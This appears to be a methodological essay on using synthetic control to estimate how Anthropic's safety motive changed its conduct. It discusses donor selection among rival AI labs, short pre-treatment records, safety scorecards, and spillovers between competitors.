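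If xAI does owe its existence to Anthropic, its untreated outcome would be undefined, like Anthropic's own, because neither company would exist in a world without Anthropic. This problem may not arise for the replacement question, which imagines that the same researchers founded an ordinary company in 2021. That company might have intensified the race just as much, in which case xAI would have appeared in that world too.

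Donors can also disappear. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, and Inflection is no longer a serious candidate. A researcher who chooses donors from the companies still at the frontier in 2026 leaves out those that fell behind. The survivors may be unusual, perhaps because releasing models quickly and spending little on testing helped them survive. In that case, a blend of survivors would look more reckless than the ordinary company that might have taken Anthropic's place, since that company could easily have failed. The comparison would make Anthropic look better than it should.

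Existing scorecards have this bias built in. The Future of Life Institute mainly selects the companies that have deployed the most capable models, as ranked by a public leaderboard from April 2026, though it also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

### What an average of unlike companies can hide

Averaging very different donors can cause an error that economists call interpolation bias, and AI developers differ enough to make it a serious risk. Anthropic makes its money by selling access to its models. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and Alibaba from online shopping and cloud computing, so either could give its models away for years if that helped the rest of its business.

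Developers in different countries also face different rules. The institute judged that Alibaba's and DeepSeek's ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. A blend that gives Alibaba a weight of 0.3 would therefore partly reflect regulation that an ordinary company in San Francisco would not have faced.

People disagree about which companies are at the frontier. One forum commenter argued that xAI is no longer a frontier lab, partly because all eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders have left. Another cited an estimate that xAI was only about three months behind.

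Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety-motivated lab has 2,000 staff and its only two donors have 200 and 3,800. Equal weights give an average of 2,000, which matches the lab's size exactly. The outcome is how many weeks each company spends testing a model before release. The small donor takes 2 weeks, and the large one takes 20 because several departments have to approve every release. The blend therefore predicts that the lab would spend 11 weeks on testing if it had no safety motive.

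But only very large companies have all those departments, and an ordinary company with 2,000 staff would test for 5 weeks. If the lab tests for 8, its motive has added 3 weeks. The estimated effect, however, is 8 − 11 = −3, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the lab's concern for safety shortened testing by 3 weeks.

Anthropic has no long record from before the treatment. Such a record would expose this mistake, because the blend would have averaged 11 weeks in years when the lab took 5.

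Abadie describes a remedy that he developed with Jérémy L'Hour. Besides penalising the gap between the treated unit and the blend, it penalises the distance between the treated unit and each donor that receives weight. For a single treated unit, the weights make this total as small as possible:

(gap between the lab and the blend)² + λ × [w2·(distance to donor 2)² + w3·(distance to donor 3)² + …]

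The constant λ sets how much the individual distances count. When λ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary synthetic control, and as λ grows, the blend moves towards the single most similar donor. In the example, with staff measured in thousands, the gap between the lab and the blend is 0 and each donor is 1.8 away from the lab. With λ at 1, the total is 0² + 1.8² = 3.24. A third donor with 2,500 staff, used alone, would give a total of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and it would get all the weight.

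Of the ten candidate donors, OpenAI has the business most like Anthropic's. It sells similar models to similar customers and once employed Anthropic's founders. But it is also one of the candidates most likely to have received the treatment, which here is a safety purpose. The developers with the weakest claim to that purpose tend to be conglomerates, much younger companies or companies in other countries. Giving OpenAI more weight can therefore reduce interpolation bias, the error that comes from averaging developers unlike Anthropic, but it makes the blend depend more on a donor that may be partly treated.

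### What the scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute's index, now in its fourth edition, is the closest thing to a common record of these companies' conduct. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them. The winter scores in the table come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Z.ai is a Chinese developer.

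| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
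| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

These grades are useful for comparing what companies disclose and do, but they are less suitable as the outcome in a study of motive. One indicator covers whether a company's legal structure commits it to putting safety before profit, which is close to the treatment itself. A researcher would have to remove such indicators before using the score, because otherwise part of the estimated effect would simply reflect the motive.

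The evidence is also uneven because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The institute admits that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. If a company is careful but discloses little, its score will be too low, and including it in the blend will exaggerate Anthropic's lead.

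Stelling and colleagues rated only the published safety frameworks of twelve companies, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The frameworks are written commitments, which a company may not keep. The two scorecards aren't fully independent, because the institute used a set of indicators from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their work, although the institute's own reviewers gave the grades.

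Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion. Like a synthetic control, this composite combines several companies into an imaginary one, but it takes the best value on each criterion instead of an average. It shows what a company could achieve by copying its peers, and an ordinary company in Anthropic's place is very unlikely to have copied all of them.

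On some criteria, no weighted average of the other developers can match Anthropic. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk. The next-highest score was 25%, shared by Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42, and the median was zero, so any weighted average of the other eleven is at most 25%. Anthropic also has the highest overall score in the institute's index, so no weighted average of its rivals can match that score either.

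If Anthropic's scores were from before the treatment, falling outside the convex hull of the donors' scores would count against using the method. But they are all from after the treatment, when a real effect might also put Anthropic outside the hull. The scorecards therefore can't show whether Anthropic's safety motive made it unusual or whether it would have been unusual anyway.

For the same reason, a ranking doesn't estimate the effect of a safety motive. In summer 2026 Anthropic scored 0.38 points more than OpenAI and 1.56 more than the average of the other eight companies. Either gap equals the effect of Anthropic's motive only if Anthropic would have scored the same as the comparison group without it. Its founders were experienced researchers who had already worked at a lab with safety aims. They might have run a fairly careful company even under an ordinary charter, and then part of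 the lead would have existed anyway.

A change in the lead does not solve the problem either. Anthropic's lead over DeepSeek grew from 1.65 to 2.19 points between the two editions entirely because DeepSeek's score fell. Anthropic's own score hardly moved. The institute also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, and brought in a new reviewer, so some of the movement may come from a change in the measure.

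### How many candidates are left

A strict reading of the four questions leaves no donors for the replacement question. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence may all have received the treatment. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot are too young. Microsoft and Alibaba have very different businesses from Anthropic's, and the institute doesn't grade Microsoft.

Meta is the only remaining candidate. It has no founding safety aim, existed well before 2021 and answers the institute's survey. It fails a strict test because advertising pays for its AI work and it rebuilt its AI division in 2025. A more lenient researcher might keep Meta, but the synthetic control would then compare the safety-motivated lab with only one rival.

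Accepting partly treated donors would make OpenAI and Google DeepMind eligible again, but the estimate would probably be too small. For the first Responsible Scaling Policy, a researcher who tolerates the differences in size and business could use Meta and Microsoft, though only for those eight months before the Seoul summit. The replacement study therefore has at most three donors, compared with sixteen for West Germany. All three compete with Anthropic for researchers and customers.

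## Choosing weights with almost no history before the treatment

Even if everyone accepted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as donors, a researcher would still have to choose a weight for each. Researchers had thirty years of national accounts for West Germany, but an AI developer's record before the treatment can be a few months long, or empty.

### Why a long, close fit counts as evidence

Abadie explains the value of a long record with a model of how outcomes arise without the treatment. For company j at date t, the outcome is

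Y = δ_t + θ_t Z_j + λ_t μ_j + ε_jt

If Y is the share of staff who work on safety, the terms might mean this:

- δ_t is a trend that moves every company equally.
- Z_j stands for characteristics of the company that the researcher can observe, such as its size, and θ_t for how much they matter at that date.
- μ_j stands for characteristics that nobody records, such as how managers react to a warning from their own researchers, and λ_t for how much those matter at that date.
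- ε_jt is a passing shock to one company, such as the resignation of a whole team. These shocks average zero.

Economists call this a factor model, because a few shared forces, or factors, drive every company's outcome to different degrees.

The common trend δ_t drops out of the comparison because the weights sum to one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. If that retreat affected all four equally, a blend of the other three would fall as much as Anthropic, and the researcher wouldn't attribute the fall to anything Anthropic had done alone.

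A blend with the same Z and μ as the treated lab would give an unbiased estimate. The researcher can match Z directly, but can match μ only through its effect on past outcomes. If a blend has the wrong μ, a temporary shock may still hide the difference on one date, but such shocks are very unlikely to hide it on thirty dates in a row.

Abadie and his co-authors used this intuition to derive a bound on the bias. If the blend reproduces the lab's observed characteristics and past outcomes, the bound shrinks as T0, the number of pre-treatment dates, grows. It rises with the size of the passing shocks, the number of hidden characteristics and the number of donors, because each extra donor adds another chance of a lucky match. This is a problem for a study of AI labs, where researchers short of good donors would naturally add some doubtful ones.

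A close fit matters as much as a long record. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) cites a result by Ferman and Pinto that when the fit is imperfect and hidden characteristics also influence which unit gets the treatment, the bias can persist however long the record is. This probably applies to Anthropic, since whatever led its founders to start a safety-motivated lab would also have affected how they ran an ordinary one.

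Even a long, close fit can be a coincidence if the outcomes drift over time. Liu and Xu (2026) explain in *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* that series that drift independently can still move together by chance, and that a longer record doesn't fix this. Staff numbers and computing power have grown quickly at most frontier developers, so a blend could follow Anthropic's growth for years without otherwise resembling the company.

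When records are short, the weights may overfit, which means they match the noise. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) gives an extreme example with one pre-treatment date. The treated unit's outcome averages 1 without treatment and every donor's averages 0, all with random noise. With enough donors, the researcher can probably find a blend that matches the treated unit exactly, but it consists of donors that happened to score high on that date. Afterwards those donors average 0 again while the treated unit still averages 1, so the researcher finds an effect of 1 where none exists.

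Pickett and colleagues also tested the method on data they simulated from American employment records, with a known effect added. They tried nine versions of synthetic control and related methods, and ranked them by pre-treatment fit and by error. With 50 pre-treatment dates, the most common result was that the version with the closest fit also had the smallest error, but the third most common was that it had the largest. When they cut the record to 20 dates and then to 5, a close fit became an even weaker sign of a good standard synthetic control.

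### How many dates there are

For a lab treated at its founding, T0 is zero. There are no earlier outcomes to match, so every set of weights fits equally well, and a synthetic Anthropic made entirely of Meta fits as well as one made entirely of OpenAI. *Graph-regularized synthetic control for spatial panels with post-only treated locations* (Seya, Moriwaki and Murakami, 2026) studies the same problem in places that enter a dataset only after a policy has begun, such as newly surveyed plots of land.

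The remedy uses information from other treated places. If a neighbouring plot has a price history, the method uses that history to find the neighbour's weights and assumes that the new plot's weights are similar. For Anthropic, the neighbour would have to be another safety-motivated lab with a record from before it became safety-motivated. Safe Superintelligence doesn't qualify because, like Anthropic, it has had its safety purpose since its founding.

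The founders' earlier work is a poor substitute for Anthropic's missing history, because much of it took place at OpenAI, which is itself a candidate donor. If the researcher used OpenAI's conduct up to 2020 as Anthropic's history, OpenAI would match it perfectly because the two records would be the same. OpenAI also changed when it lost those founders, so the match would describe the company as it was before they left.

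A later decision provides more earlier data for choosing weights. The table shows the number of dates available before Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and before its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Record | Before September 2023 | Before April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases and training compute, which the research group Epoch AI tracks | Two main public releases: Claude (March 2023) and Claude 2 (July 2023) | More than ten releases |
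| Foundation Model Transparency Index | One at most (October 2023 edition) | Three editions: October 2023, May 2024, December 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute's safety index | None | Three editions: December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 |

Two releases give only one interval, so a study of whether the policy slowed Anthropic down would have only one figure from before the policy to match. Records of training compute could include research models that Anthropic never released, but outsiders often have to estimate how much compute was used.

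Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. Its first edition scored ten companies on 100 indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. That edition came out a month after Anthropic's policy, so its scores count as pre-treatment data only if the evidence behind them is older than the policy.

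The later editions don't form a consistent series with the first. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) found that the reports developers submitted for the second edition revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators (Stanford University, 2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score fell by 17 points to 41. Some of that fall must reflect stricter questions and newly added companies, but nobody can tell from the scores how much.

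A researcher might do better by building a series from old public documents, such as a quarterly count of the safety papers each company published. From early 2021 to September 2023, that would give about ten quarters. The counts would be small and erratic, and this kind of noise raises the bias bound. Counting by month would give thirty-odd dates but not three times the information, because if a shock lasts a year, twelve monthly figures add little to what one annual figure shows about it.

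### Two perfect fits that disagree

The following numbers are invented. A lab and four donors have safety scores on two dates before a decision and one date after it, and higher scores are better.

| | First date | Second date | After the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 4 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Donor A | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Donor B | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Donor C | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Donor D | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Half A, half B | 4 | 5 | 7 |
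| Half C, half D | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |

Both blends match the lab exactly on both early dates, so the early scores don't favour either one. The A–B blend predicts a later score of 7, so the lab's actual score of 6.5 is half a point worse than predicted. The C–D blend predicts 5.5, so the lab's score is one point better than predicted.

Any mixture of the two blends also fits perfectly, so the estimated effect can be anything from −0.5 to 1. A mixture of two-thirds A–B and one-third C–D predicts exactly 6.5, which implies no effect. The choice of donors can therefore determine the result without anyone noticing. If the researcher leaves out D, only the A–B blend fits perfectly and the decision looks harmful, but if the researcher leaves out B instead, only the C–D blend fits perfectly and the decision looks beneficial.

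*Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* (Zhang, Chung and Talebpour, 2026) gives the general condition for this. The weights are not unique if the researcher can shift some weight between donors without changing the total or any of the matched values. Here, moving equal amounts from A and B to C and D leaves them all unchanged. Such a shift always exists mathematically when there are at least two more donors than matched values, although it may require a negative weight.

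Using only three donors usually removes this ambiguity, but it doesn't make the answer more trustworthy. Two early scores are just enough to determine the weights on three donors. If the lab's scores lie within the donors' range, the fit will be perfect whether or not the donors resemble the lab, and the researcher has no third score to check it against.

Abadie and L'Hour's penalised estimator chooses between the blends by favouring donors that individually resemble the treated unit. On the two early dates, the squared distance from the lab is 8 for A and for B, and 1 for C and for D. The penalty therefore selects C and D, and the researcher reports an effect of 1. That is reasonable if companies with similar scores tend to develop in similar ways. But two dates are too few to test that assumption, and the results no longer show that the blends give different estimates.

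*Synthetic Control with Weight Uncertainty* (Koo and Guo, 2025) proposes keeping every set of weights compatible with the pre-treatment record and working out the range of effects they imply. It reports the value in that range closest to zero. In this example the range is −0.5 to 1, so the reported effect is 0. This is a more honest summary, since the scores don't show whether the decision helped.

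### A lab that no blend can match

Unlike the lab in the example, Anthropic often lies outside the donors' convex hull. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave it the best score in every area. OpenAI has since taken the lead in risk assessment, but only after the Mythos decision, so that score can't be used to choose weights for a study of the decision.

On the overall score, the closest blend in that December edition is OpenAI alone, with a gap of 0.36 points before the decision. In the July 2026 edition the gap was 0.38, so the lead had grown by only 0.02. A researcher who did not subtract the earlier gap would attribute the full 0.38 points to the decision.

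Transparency scores pose less of a problem, because IBM got 95 in the 2025 index, the highest score of any company. With IBM in the donor pool, a blend could match Anthropic's overall score. But it would average IBM with much more secretive companies, and IBM's business is very different from Anthropic's.

The usual remedy for a treated unit outside the hull is to compare changes instead of levels, as in the 0.02 figure. This assumes that companies at different levels would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Abadie warns that this can be wrong for countries, since under some theories of growth, poor countries catch up with rich ones. Safety scores could converge in the same way, because a company near the top of a scale has little room to rise, while one near the bottom can improve by copying a document someone else has published.

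Comparing changes also leaves fewer data points to match. In the two-date example, each company has only one early change: +1 for the lab, +1 for A, +1 for B, +2 for C and 0 for D. A alone matches the lab perfectly, and so does B alone. A's later change implies a score of 6 for the lab, and B's implies 8. The possible effects now run from −1.5 to 1, a wider range than before. Differencing also doubles the variance of the passing shocks if they are independent from one date to the next.

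When outcomes drift, differencing reduces the risk of a coincidental match, as Liu and Xu acknowledge, but it also discards shared trends that help to identify the right donors. Their method balances these two effects by testing its predictions on successive stretches of the pre-treatment record. Two or three editions of an index don't provide enough stretches for those tests.

### When the industry changes around the lab

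The factor model assumes that each company's hidden characteristics stay the same throughout the data, which limits how far back even a researcher short of data can go. This assumption is hard to believe for data that span ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when OpenAI suddenly had a hugely popular consumer product and Google hurried to respond. How OpenAI treated safety as a research lab in 2021 may be a poor guide to how it would treat safety with millions of customers.

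Abadie suggests giving more weight to recent dates when such a break is likely. For the scaling policy, that would mean relying mostly on the ten months after ChatGPT appeared, which would leave about three of the ten or so quarters in a hand-built series of safety papers. A longer record lowers the bias bound only if the companies stay recognisably the same throughout it, and AI companies haven't stayed the same for very long.

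A shock that reaches every company can also distort the comparison if it hits the treated company harder. *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (Spruk, 2026) shows this with Iran. In 2012 the European Union embargoed Iranian oil, and two years later the world oil price fell by more than half. Oil income had averaged 23% of Iran's GDP, compared with 17% for the most oil-dependent donor country. A synthetic Iran matched the real country's income very closely before 2012 but was 15.5 percentage points less dependent on oil.

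The close fit was possible because oil prices and most emerging economies had been rising together. Iran's growth could have come from oil or from something else, and the early data fit either explanation. The standard method estimated that sanctions cut Iranian income per head by 12% in 2012–15 and by a lasting 8% after that. When Spruk adjusted for oil dependence, the 12% loss remained but the lasting loss disappeared. He concludes only that these donors can't show a lasting effect, not that there was none.

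No choice of weights could have solved this, because even the most oil-dependent donor was less exposed than Iran. A lab that rents its computing power could have a similar problem. In another invented example, the lab rents 90% of its computing power and its donors rent between 20% and 70%. If a sharp rise in rents cuts the share of staff working on safety by 1 point for every 10 points of dependence on renting, the lab's share will fall at least 2 points further than any blend's. A researcher might mistakenly attribute that gap to a decision the lab had just made.

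Spruk also gives a limit on the bias such changes can cause. Ignoring noise, the bias at a later date is at most the pre-treatment misfit multiplied by a number that measures how unusual the shared forces are at that date compared with the pre-treatment period. In the Iranian study, values above about 3.5 are a warning sign, and the number reaches 31 by 2024, so even a tiny misfit can become a large error. Calculating the number normally requires at least as many pre-treatment dates as there are shared forces, which a study of the scaling policy might not have.

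### Whether more information can replace a longer record

Other information about the companies is the most obvious substitute for a history. Abadie recommends adding strong predictors of the outcome when there are few pre-treatment dates, because they leave less of the outcome to be explained by hidden characteristics and noise. For an AI lab, these predictors might be staff numbers, funding and computing power.

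The gain may be modest. In the simulations by Pickett and colleagues with five pre-treatment dates, adding such predictors tended to reduce the error only slightly. Those simulations also favored the predictors, because the researchers had used the same variables to generate the outcomes. Nobody knows whether funding or computing power predicts how a developer treats safety.

The predictors also must not be affected by the treatment. A researcher studying a decision made in 2023 can use figures from 2022, but if the treatment is Anthropic's founding, every figure about the company comes from after it already had its safety motive. That motive may have attracted some investors and put off others, so matching on funding could remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

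An augmented synthetic control uses a regression to correct for differences the weights leave unmatched. Suppose a lab scored 40 before the treatment and the closest blend scored 30. Among the donors, each extra point on the early score goes with an extra half point on the later score, on average. If the blend later scores 34, the corrected prediction for the lab is 34 + 0.5 × (40 − 30) = 39.

This takes the estimate outside the donors' range, which makes it attractive for a lab as extreme as Anthropic. But the half-point slope comes entirely from companies that scored lower, so the researcher has to assume that it still holds at 40. With OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as the only donors, the slope would rest on three points. The correction that Spruk uses for Iran needs even more donors, because it also allows for each donor's earlier growth. With only three, that regression would fit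 perfectly whatever the true relationship was.

Across the simulations by Pickett and colleagues, the augmented method generally had smaller errors than the standard one, but its advantage shrank as the record got shorter. They suspect the method had begun to fit the noise. They recommend the augmented method in general, but a study of the scaling policy would have even less data than their shortest simulation unless the researcher built a new series.

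Researchers can test a blend before trusting it by backdating the treatment. They pretend it happened earlier, choose weights using only data from before that false date, and check whether the blend keeps tracking the treated unit until the real date. Abadie did this for West Germany by moving reunification from 1990 to 1980. The synthetic West Germany tracked the real one through the 1980s, and a gap opened only around 1990, even though he chose the weights without using the actual date of reunification.

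In the two-date example, the researcher would choose weights from the first date and test them on the second. The A–B and C–D blends both correctly predict a score of 5 on the second date, but they still lead to different conclusions about whether the decision helped.

Neither index has enough early editions to attempt this for the scaling policy. For the Mythos decision, a researcher could backdate the decision to autumn 2025, choose weights from the first two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, and see how well they predict the third. This would test the blend on only one date, whereas synthetic West Germany had to match the real one for ten years.

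## How rivalry between AI developers breaks the no-interference assumption

Anthropic's defenders and critics both believe it has changed its rivals, but they disagree about how. When Anthropic announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it hoped other frontier labs would adopt similar policies. It hoped this might start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to solve safety problems because solving them lets them build bigger models. Its critics think it mostly made OpenAI and Google hurry by giving them another strong competitor.

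If either side is right, Anthropic has changed how OpenAI and Google behave, and the no-interference assumption is false. A defender who credits Anthropic with improving OpenAI's safety policy can't also use OpenAI to show what a lab does without Anthropic's influence. A critic who blames Anthropic for Google's haste likewise can't treat Google's pace as normal. Using these rivals as donors requires assuming that Anthropic hasn't affected them, which means giving up both the "race to the top" and the charge that Anthropic sped up the race.

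Anthropic's "calculated bet" also implies interference, because a safety-focused lab at the frontier takes customers, researchers and computing power that other companies would have had.

The no-interference assumption applies to one outcome at a time, so rivals that Anthropic influenced in one way may still be usable as donors for a different outcome. If Anthropic changed its rivals' written policies but not how fast they train models, they could serve as donors only in a study of speed. This would require some evidence that the influence on policies had not reached training schedules, because the two are connected. A company that hurries a release has fewer weeks to test the model, and a policy that requires more tests can delay the release.

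A tiny spillover would barely distort an estimate, so the size of each spillover matters. Researchers have measured competition for customers quite well, but the evidence on safety practices consists mostly of dates.

### Competition for customers

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major AI company. They tracked each model version separately and called a version "frontier" if it was among the most capable tenth on sale when it appeared. After its first few weeks on sale, the median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and about 96% within a year. A trained model doesn't wear out, and the companies seldom changed their prices, so the losses came from better alternatives arriving.

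To work out who took the lost share, Zhang and colleagues assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, stay equally appealing to buyers. If the combined share of those old versions shrinks, then the rest of the market must have become more attractive, and they could divide the loss among the products that gained. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily buyers move between versions from the same company.

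The four-fifths figure is imprecise. It comes from 28 versions that were still on sale after a year, and when the researchers required the old versions to be at least a year old, the rivals' part fell to 53%. OpenRouter's customers also switch unusually easily, and the data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. The speed of the decline depends heavily on the task. A frontier version lost half its share of programming use in nine weeks but none of its share of translation use.

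Business customers move more slowly, but they have also changed the balance between developers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27% and Google's rose from 7% to 21%. Only 11% of business teams had changed provider in the past year. Most seem to add a second provider instead of dropping the first, which can still reduce the first provider's share.

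When the outcome is a market share, interference is unavoidable because the shares sum to 100%. Anthropic's gain of 28 points and Google's gain of 14 were matched by losses of 23 points for OpenAI and 19 for all the smaller companies together. If a decision by Anthropic raises its share by 10 points, its rivals must lose 10 points between them. If there are two rivals and each loses 5, the gap between Anthropic and an equal blend of them widens by 15 points, although the decision raised Anthropic's share by only 10.

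The demand model that Zhang and colleagues estimated also gives a rough estimate of the effect of one developer's absence. In the simplest version of that model, when an option disappears, its buyers spread over the remaining options in proportion to their existing shares. In spring 2026, near the end of the main data, the three leading developers together held about 81% of the market, or 27% each if they had split it equally. Removing one would then raise the other two from 27% to 37% each. This calculation holds the remaining developers' AI models and prices fixed, but they would probably have chosen both differently with one fewer competitor.

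When revenue is measured in dollars rather than as a share of the market, one developer's gain no longer automatically lowers the others' figures, but developers still compete for customers. Total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version that lasted the year earned only 8% less at the end of the year, despite losing over nine tenths of its share. A donor's revenue can grow quickly even while a competitor is taking customers the donor would otherwise have won.

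### Responses to a rival's release

Anthropic's release dates seem to follow its rivals'. Between February 2024 and May 2026, 30 frontier versions entered the main part of the OpenRouter data. Eight were Anthropic's, and the median one came out a week after the most recent rival release. If the 22 rival versions had appeared at random times over those 27 months, the typical gap would have been three or four weeks. A week looks short by comparison, but eight releases is a small sample, and launches can cluster for other reasons, such as several developers getting new chips around the same time.

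Even if the timing is deliberate, it shows rivals influencing Anthropic. The no-interference assumption is about whether Anthropic influences its rivals. Rivals that ignored Anthropic could still be clean donors, however closely Anthropic watched them.

Rivals release models too often for researchers to detect responses by comparing the weeks after a release with quieter weeks. In the four weeks after a rival released a comparable or better model, an existing version's revenue share fell by about 23% on average. Zhang and colleagues found only 310 four-week periods in which a version faced no such release, and the share fell by about 21% in those too. Most of these periods belonged to models far from the frontier. Frontier models as a group had only three such periods in the whole dataset, which the researchers considered too few for a control group.

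The Chinese developer Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 shows more clearly how one lab affects others. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that between July 15 and 17, shares in two other Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and MiniMax, fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. The conglomerate Alibaba fell by only 0.7%, and Xiaomi rose. American developers responded by quickly releasing models of their own. After DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025, they had responded partly by publishing models that anyone could download.

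Taboga treats these patterns as descriptive, because company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also moved markets that week. Some of the American releases must have been close to ready anyway. Still, general market news can't easily explain a 35% fall in two days when the main American share index fell by 1.5%.

A researcher using synthetic control wants donors that resemble the treated lab, but the lab may affect those donors most. The developers that most resembled Moonshot, because they also relied on selling models for their income, seem to have suffered most from its release, while the conglomerates hardly suffered.

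Developers may also respond to rivals when choosing what to improve. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that developers improve more in capabilities where they trail their competitors. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top-ranked model and the tenth-ranked fell by 53%. This could happen because companies watch each other and work on their weaknesses, or simply because it is easier to improve from a low score than from a high one.

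### Where the safety policies came from

Published safety frameworks are the best evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes their common design. The company decides in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous without extra safeguards. It commits to adding those safeguards if a model develops such capabilities, or to holding back further scaling and release if the safeguards seem inadequate.

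The order of publication and the common design suggest copying, but governments were also pressing all these companies at the same time. In autumn 2023 the British government asked leading developers, including Meta and Microsoft, to publish their safety policies before an international summit at Bletchley Park. In October, only about five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI said it was working on its own policy for managing the risks of more capable models. OpenAI may well have started before it saw Anthropic's.

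Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to produce similar frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. For companies that published just before the Paris summit, the deadline explains the timing much better than an Anthropic document that was already well over a year old. Pistillo also mentions 17 Chinese developers that made similar commitments.

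But Anthropic may have influenced other companies indirectly, through governments. The Seoul commitments asked companies to define unacceptable levels of risk and set out safeguards, much like the policy Anthropic had published eight months earlier. If officials borrowed the idea from Anthropic, a company that was just obeying officials was still responding to Anthropic. If officials and Anthropic instead both took the idea from researchers outside the companies who were promoting such policies in 2023, the resemblance would not show that Anthropic had any influence.

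On this evidence, Anthropic probably affected the form of its rivals' policies, since it gave them a finished example to work from. It is much less clear whether OpenAI would have had a policy at all without Anthropic. Drafts, internal messages and testimony from people who worked on the policies would help settle this. Influencing a company's policy document also doesn't necessarily change its conduct, so a study of how long companies test their models would need separate evidence.

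Three other channels are plausible but harder to measure:

- **Staff.** A safety researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic raises one company's count and lowers the other's, at least until OpenAI hires a replacement.
- **Published research.** Rivals can adopt any technique Anthropic publishes, whether it makes models safer or just more capable. Some of the research that critics blame for the race, such as the 2020 work on how language models improve with scale, came from Anthropic's founders while they were still at OpenAI, so it can't be an effect of founding Anthropic.
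- **Distillation.** A developer can train its model on the outputs of a rival's, which would pass on some of the rival's abilities and perhaps some of its habits. Taboga regards the cost and effectiveness of this as unresolved.

Economists have had similar trouble telling imitation from shared circumstances in ordinary industries. In *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?* (2014), Mark Leary and Michael Roberts studied how much American companies borrow. Companies in the same industry often borrow similar amounts because they face the same conditions. To isolate changes that began with one company, Leary and Roberts used movements in its share price that neither the market nor the industry could explain. They found that its peers changed their borrowing in response. Smaller, less successful companies responded strongly to larger, more successful ones, but the leaders responded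 little to smaller companies.

Borrowing is very different from AI safety, but if AI developers follow a similar pattern, Anthropic's influence would have grown. In 2021 it was a small start-up that Google could easily ignore. By 2025 it had the largest share of business spending on language models among the three leading developers. OpenAI's and Google's records from Anthropic's first year or two would then be the least affected by Anthropic, but in that period Anthropic had little time to behave differently from an ordinary company.

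### Laws and agreements that reach several labs at once

Unlike a spillover, a common shock changes several companies for a reason unrelated to the treatment. If it affects them all equally, it drops out of the comparison. Both change several companies at about the same time, so telling them apart requires knowing why the companies changed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it became law. If legislators would have passed the same law without Anthropic, the law's effects on OpenAI and Google are a common shock. But if Anthropic's support was decisive, or if its own policy persuaded legislators that the requirement was practical, those effects are spillovers from Anthropic's existence.

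The answer also depends on which treatment the researcher is studying. Anthropic decided to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, so the law can't be a spillover from that decision. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came five months after the decision, so the dates don't rule out a connection.

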